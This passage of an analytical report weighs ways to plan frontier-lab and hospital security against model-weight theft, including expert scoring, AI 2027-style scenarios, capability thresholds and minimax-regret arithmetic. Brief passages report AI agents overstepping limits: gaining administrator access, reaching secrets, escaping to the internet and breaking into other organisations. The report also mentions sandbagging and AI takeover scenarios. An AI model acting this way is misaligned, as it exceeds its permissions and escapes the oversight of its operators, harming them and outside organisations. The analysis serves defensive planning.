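In its study of model weight theft, RAND scored attack methods from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). It collected first estimates from 32 experts, showed them provisional scores, asked for corrections and then held workshops where they could debate the scores. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published scores are therefore what RAND calls a "center of mass" of opinion rather than averages. RAND ignored any claim that real cases contradicted.

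This is a good way to catch mistakes, but it can make agreement look stronger than it is. RAND encouraged the experts to focus on scores they thought were wrong, so an unchallenged score may mean everyone agreed or nobody looked closely.

RAND doesn't explain why its experts agreed much more about criminals than about states, but its other findings suggest a reason. Opinions varied least about ordinary digital break-ins, which security companies investigate constantly, and varied widely about methods that academics rarely study or that few attackers use. Most of the best-funded state attacks also stay secret, so experts may have seen only a few to check their hunches against, whereas many criminal cases are known. If secrecy is the reason, another 32 interviews would hardly help unless the new experts had seen classified cases. A simple test would be to compare the answers of the six experts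 from national security agencies with everyone else's.

In May 2025 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts about the theft of research know-how, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco and ten in writing. The experts answered yes or no to whether each attack was feasible and whether a defence could stop it. The researchers combined the answers into scores on a five-point scale and compared the attackers' scores with the defences' scores to find where a security level was too weak or too strong.

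A yes-or-no answer is quick to give, but it makes the middle of the scale hard to interpret. A score of 3 presumably means that about half the experts said yes. They may all have found it a close call, or half may have been certain that the attack works and the other half certain that it doesn't. In the second case, a laboratory should find out what each group has seen before it spends much money.

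Expert judgement is useful for finding missing defences and identifying where experts disagree. It is much less reliable for estimating how often a state will try to steal a model and succeed, because experts who make these estimates rarely find out whether they were right.

### Following one future in detail

The writer of a scenario picks one plausible future and works out what would happen in what order. A well-known example is AI 2027, published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplies the details on security. Two fictional companies lead the field, with the American OpenBrain about six months ahead of the Chinese DeepCent. In early 2027 China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model. OpenBrain reaches level 5 only in December, with help from the US government.

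Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole scenario has only about an 11% chance. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, accepts that detail has this effect in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), but thinks working through a specific version is still valuable, even if that version is unlikely.

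A scenario also shows only one outcome for each uncertain step. Dean polled about ten people in January 2025, and they gave a 47% chance that the US government would discover such a theft within a month. In the story, the government finds out. The same people gave a 41.5% chance that a data centre like OpenAI's planned Stargate cluster would meet SL5 before 2028, and in the story the leading American project meets it just in time. Dean discloses both adjustments and argues that they fit a world in which AI advances quickly.

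In an earlier poll, 21 of 27 people at an AI security workshop agreed that a state would most likely steal weights from an American company before 2030. People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most, so the poll is weak evidence that such a theft will happen.

Dean forecast that the leading American company would be at level 3 by December 2026. Two anonymous sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, which matches this part of the forecast well. However, Dean's level 3 requires a 95% chance of stopping a gang or an insider from stealing the weights within two months, and nobody has shown that either company would meet that requirement.

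The forecast was less helpful about AI agents. For December 2026, Dean gave a 1% chance of "partial subversion", in which an AI runs unmonitored work on its company's computers and people can't regain control without shutting the machines down. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to some of its research computers. They also reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, report that an OpenAI agent reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. They also report that a Meta model broke into another company's systems during a test that Irregular ran. Irregular blamed the same faulty set-up as in Anthropic's tests.

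OpenAI contained its agents after an alarm, so the incident probably doesn't meet Dean's definition, and it doesn't refute the 1% figure. But his three categories all concern an AI that takes lasting control or copies itself, so they don't cover an agent that breaks into another company to pass a test.

On theft, Dean's forecast covers only weights and research secrets, but the largest copying campaigns that US agencies have described used customer accounts. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the accused companies copied abilities from Gemini and Grok as well as Claude and GPT.

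The story's big theft happens in early 2027, so it can't be checked yet, and the date may slip. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by AI Futures, which also wrote the story, calculates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the 22 months between the story's publication and the theft would become about 34, moving the theft to early 2028. The paper also finds that the leading American companies were zero to two months apart, whereas the story had predicted three to nine.

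The scenario can help planners even if they doubt its dates. Dean estimates that even a top-priority government effort would need about 12 months to get from level 3 to level 5. In the workshop poll, 15 of 27 people doubted that six months would be enough, even with more than $100 billion. A laboratory that waits for the first theft before starting this work could therefore leave its next models exposed for most of a year, whether that theft comes in 2027 or 2032.

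### Rules tied to what a model can do

A laboratory can also decide in advance which model abilities require which level of security, so that it doesn't have to forecast dates. For example, it might require SL4 before it trains any model that can carry out a break-in that would take professionals a week. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on the rule.

Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing a measure of how dangerous a model is with a measure of how well its safeguards work. Once the danger reaches a set threshold, the safeguards must meet a threshold of their own. If they can't, the company should pause development or deployment until they do. The twelve company frameworks they examined are much vaguer. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe", and every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. With a vague rule,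 a company doesn't decide what would make it pause until it has a finished model and customers waiting for it.

The rule also needs an alarm that goes off early enough. If the difficulty of the tasks that models can do doubles at a steady rate, the alarm has to go off at:

alarm level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(building time ÷ doubling time)

If capability doubles every six months, a security measure that takes a year to put in place needs an alarm set at a quarter of the dangerous level. A measure that takes five years, such as a fortified building, needs one set at about a thousandth of that level. A model that weak would look harmless, so few boards would pay for the building because of it.

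Progress may also speed up. Dean measures an AI's hacking ability by how long a top team of five would need for tasks that the AI completes in half of its attempts. In his forecast, OpenBrain's best model reaches 5 hours in December 2026, 24 hours in April 2027 and 400 hours in August 2027. A laboratory that set its warning threshold at 24 hours would have four months before its models scored more than 16 times as high on this measure.

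Tests can miss an ability altogether. Stelling and colleagues mention the concern that an advanced model might hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer can also fail to notice what its models have done. Claude models broke into real organisations from April 2026, and Anthropic found out only when it searched its records that summer. Testing a finished model is also too late to prevent theft, because a thief could copy the weights on the day training ends. The laboratory would have to test the model repeatedly during training and leave a safety margin below each threshold.

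Such rules work well for measures that a laboratory can introduce within days or weeks, such as a lower upload limit or a shorter list of people with access, but badly for a building, which takes much longer to construct.

### Ordering the slowest things first

Some security measures, known as long-lead items, take years to put in place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include secure facilities, personnel screening and monitoring, and checks on suppliers and hardware among them. They advise any organisation that might need level 3 or higher within several years to consider preparing now, because an early start "preserves optionality" even if nobody knows when it will need the protection.

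The early stages can be fairly cheap. A laboratory can choose a site, pay for the design of a shielded building, start vetting a small group of staff and tell chip makers what it will need. Starting early saves perhaps two years if the danger grows, and the laboratory could not recover that time later by spending more. If the danger fades, it loses the fees.

An example with invented figures shows when this is worth doing. In the bad future, a capable state tries hard to steal the laboratory's models, and in the mild future no such attempt happens. The figures are total losses, including harm to the public and the cost of the security.

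| Plan | Loss in the bad future | Loss in the mild future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing new | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Order only the long-lead items | 35 | 1 | 10 |
| Build everything now | 25 | 5 | 5 |

Regret is the difference between what a plan loses and what the best plan for that future would have lost. In the bad future the best plan is to build everything, which loses 25, so doing nothing has a regret of 75. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest, a rule that needs no probabilities and is now known as minimax regret. Under this rule, the laboratory would build everything.

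Someone willing to use probabilities can compare expected losses instead. If p is the chance of the bad future, they are:

do nothing: 100p

order the long-lead items: 35p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 34p

build everything: 25p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5 + 20p

Doing nothing has the lowest expected loss if p, the chance of the bad future, is below about 1.5%. Ordering the long-lead items is best from there up to about 29%, and building everything is best above that. A laboratory that builds everything because of minimax regret is therefore acting as if p were above about 29%, whether or not its board believes that.

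The formulas are useful even without an agreed value of p. An executive who puts p at 3% and one who puts it at 25% should both order the long-lead items. They need to resolve their disagreement only if one of them would put p below 1.5% or above 29%.

### When delay costs more

In the mild future, the loss from building everything is 5. That figure has to cover the construction and all the research time that staff lose to escorts, reviews and signed code, so it may be far too low. The table shows what happens if it is higher. The losses in the bad future stay the same, because in that future the laboratory ends up with strict rules under either security plan, and the figures already include the delay.

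| Loss from building everything in the mild future | Choice under minimax regret | Building everything has the lowest expected loss if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Build everything | 29% |
| 10 | Tie with the long-lead items | 47% |
| 15 | Order the long-lead items | 58% |
| 25 | Order the long-lead items | 71% |

Tripling the cost of delay changes the choice under minimax regret and doubles the probability needed to justify building everything. This cost is much easier to measure than the chance of theft. A laboratory could have one research team work under the strict rules for a month, then compare its output with that of a similar team working without them.

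### Finding where a plan fails

Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed robust decision making, a method that begins with the plans. Analysts define what would count as failure and test each plan by computer against many possible futures, often thousands. They look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to address it and test the revised plan.

In the example, ordering the long-lead items loses only 35 in the bad future because a warning arrives in time for the laboratory to finish the work. Suppose it loses 90 if the warning comes late, and that building everything loses either 5 or 25 in the mild future, depending on how harmful the delay is. The table illustrates the idea with these four futures. It gives each plan's regret, and a plan fails if its regret is above 20.

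| Future | Do nothing new | Order the long-lead items | Build everything now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, early warning | 75 | 10 | 0 |
| Bad, late warning | 75 | 65 | 0 |
| Mild, cheap delay | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Mild, costly delay | 0 | 1 | 25 |

Doing nothing fails whenever the attack comes. Building everything fails only if there is no attack and the delay is costly. Ordering the long-lead items fails only if the warning is late, so a laboratory that prefers this plan could test its models more often to get an earlier warning. It could also commit in advance to stop training after a late warning until the protection is ready. If the pause reduced the loss from 90 to 40, the regret would be 15 and the plan would pass in all four futures. However, the laboratory would have to keep this commitment under competitive pressure, and Anthropic dropped a similar pledge in February 2026.

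The same numbers determine how reliable the warning has to be. If the bad future has a 20% chance and delay causes little loss, the chance of a late warning must be below about 11% for ordering the long-lead items to have a lower expected loss than building everything. If the bad future has a 10% chance, that limit rises to almost 50%.

Robust decision making needs a model that can calculate the losses under each plan in each possible future, and researchers have no agreed model for the theft of frontier weights. Analysts can use several competing models and look for a plan that performs acceptably in all of them. They can't include a future that no analyst has thought of, and someone still has to decide how bad a result must be to count as failure.

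### Who chooses the futures

Minimax regret ignores how likely each future is, so one extreme future can determine the choice. In the case where building everything loses 15 in the mild future, the laboratory would order only the long-lead items. Suppose there is also a possible catastrophe in which doing nothing loses 1,000, ordering the long-lead items loses 900 and building everything loses 300. The largest regret from ordering the items rises from 10 to 600, so the laboratory would build everything. It would do this even if the catastrophe had a one-in-a-million chance, in which case the average saving from the extra protection would be 0.0006.

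An opponent of heavy security could likewise add a future that favours less of it. Strict rules can delay the research that would reveal that a model is dangerous, and they leave control of the model to a few people. Suppose that in a third future the loss from such a delay is 60 if the laboratory builds everything, 10 if it orders the long-lead items, and zero otherwise. With the original figures, the largest regret from building everything rises from 5 to 60. The laboratory would now order the long-lead items, because the largest regret from doing so is still 10.

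Whoever writes the list of futures can therefore strongly influence the answer. Leaving a future out amounts to giving it a probability of zero, while minimax regret counts every future on the list equally. Choosing the list thus involves a judgement about probability, which fewer people will notice there than in the calculation. A laboratory can reduce this problem by recording why each future is on the list and letting critics of the plan add their own. It could also exclude any future that everyone involved gives less than a one-in-10,000 chance, although that brings back rough probabilities.

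Minimax regret has a stranger flaw in that a rejected plan can change the choice among the others. Suppose someone proposes cutting the laboratory's existing security to speed up research, which would gain 10 in the mild future and lose 150 in the bad one. The laboratory would reject this plan because its largest regret is 125. But the plan sets a new best result for the mild future, which raises every other plan's regret in that future by 10. With the original figures, building everything now would then have a largest regret of 15, compared with 11 for ordering the long-lead items, so the laboratory would switch to ordering those items.

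Expected loss avoids this flaw because adding an option doesn't change how the other plans compare. A laboratory would do better to calculate expected losses across the full range of probabilities its experts defend, and use regret to find the futures in which its preferred plan does badly. In the example, this mostly supports ordering the long-lead items, but the costs are invented, so we can't conclude that a real laboratory should do no more than that.

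### A procedure for a laboratory and a hospital

A laboratory and a hospital could both follow these steps:

1. Use expected annual loss for any danger with good data on similar organisations.
2. For the other dangers, take the cheap measures that help in every future that anyone involved takes seriously.
3. For each remaining measure, compare the time needed to put it in place with the warning you can expect.
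4. If the measure takes longer than that, start its cheapest stages now. Otherwise, write down what will trigger it and who must act.
5. Ask critics to describe a future in which the plan fails, including one in which the security itself does the damage, and change the plan if you can.
6. Set a date to repeat all this, and do it sooner if an incident surprises you.

The hospital can decide most of its security spending using insurance claims data on fraud and ransomware. It can cheaply reduce what its chatbot is able to read and practise working on paper. It can't know how much AI will help criminals next year, but it can wait for evidence because most of its possible responses, such as faster patching or disconnecting an agent, take only days or months. For example, it might plan to block outside email from reaching its mail assistant on the same day it receives a report that criminals are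 attacking that product.

The laboratory can use claims data to estimate its risk of invoice fraud, but not the risk that its best model will be stolen. Its cheap measures include removing spare copies of the weights and closing old accounts. A shielded data centre takes years to build and a test may give only months of warning, so the laboratory, unlike the hospital, should start on the design and the vetting before it knows whether it will need them. It should also invite outside critics, because people outside the company would bear much of the loss from a theft and some of the harm from badly designed security.

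A power company would need both approaches. It can treat its billing chatbot as the hospital would, but equipment that isolates its control systems from state hackers may take years to install, so the company should order it early.
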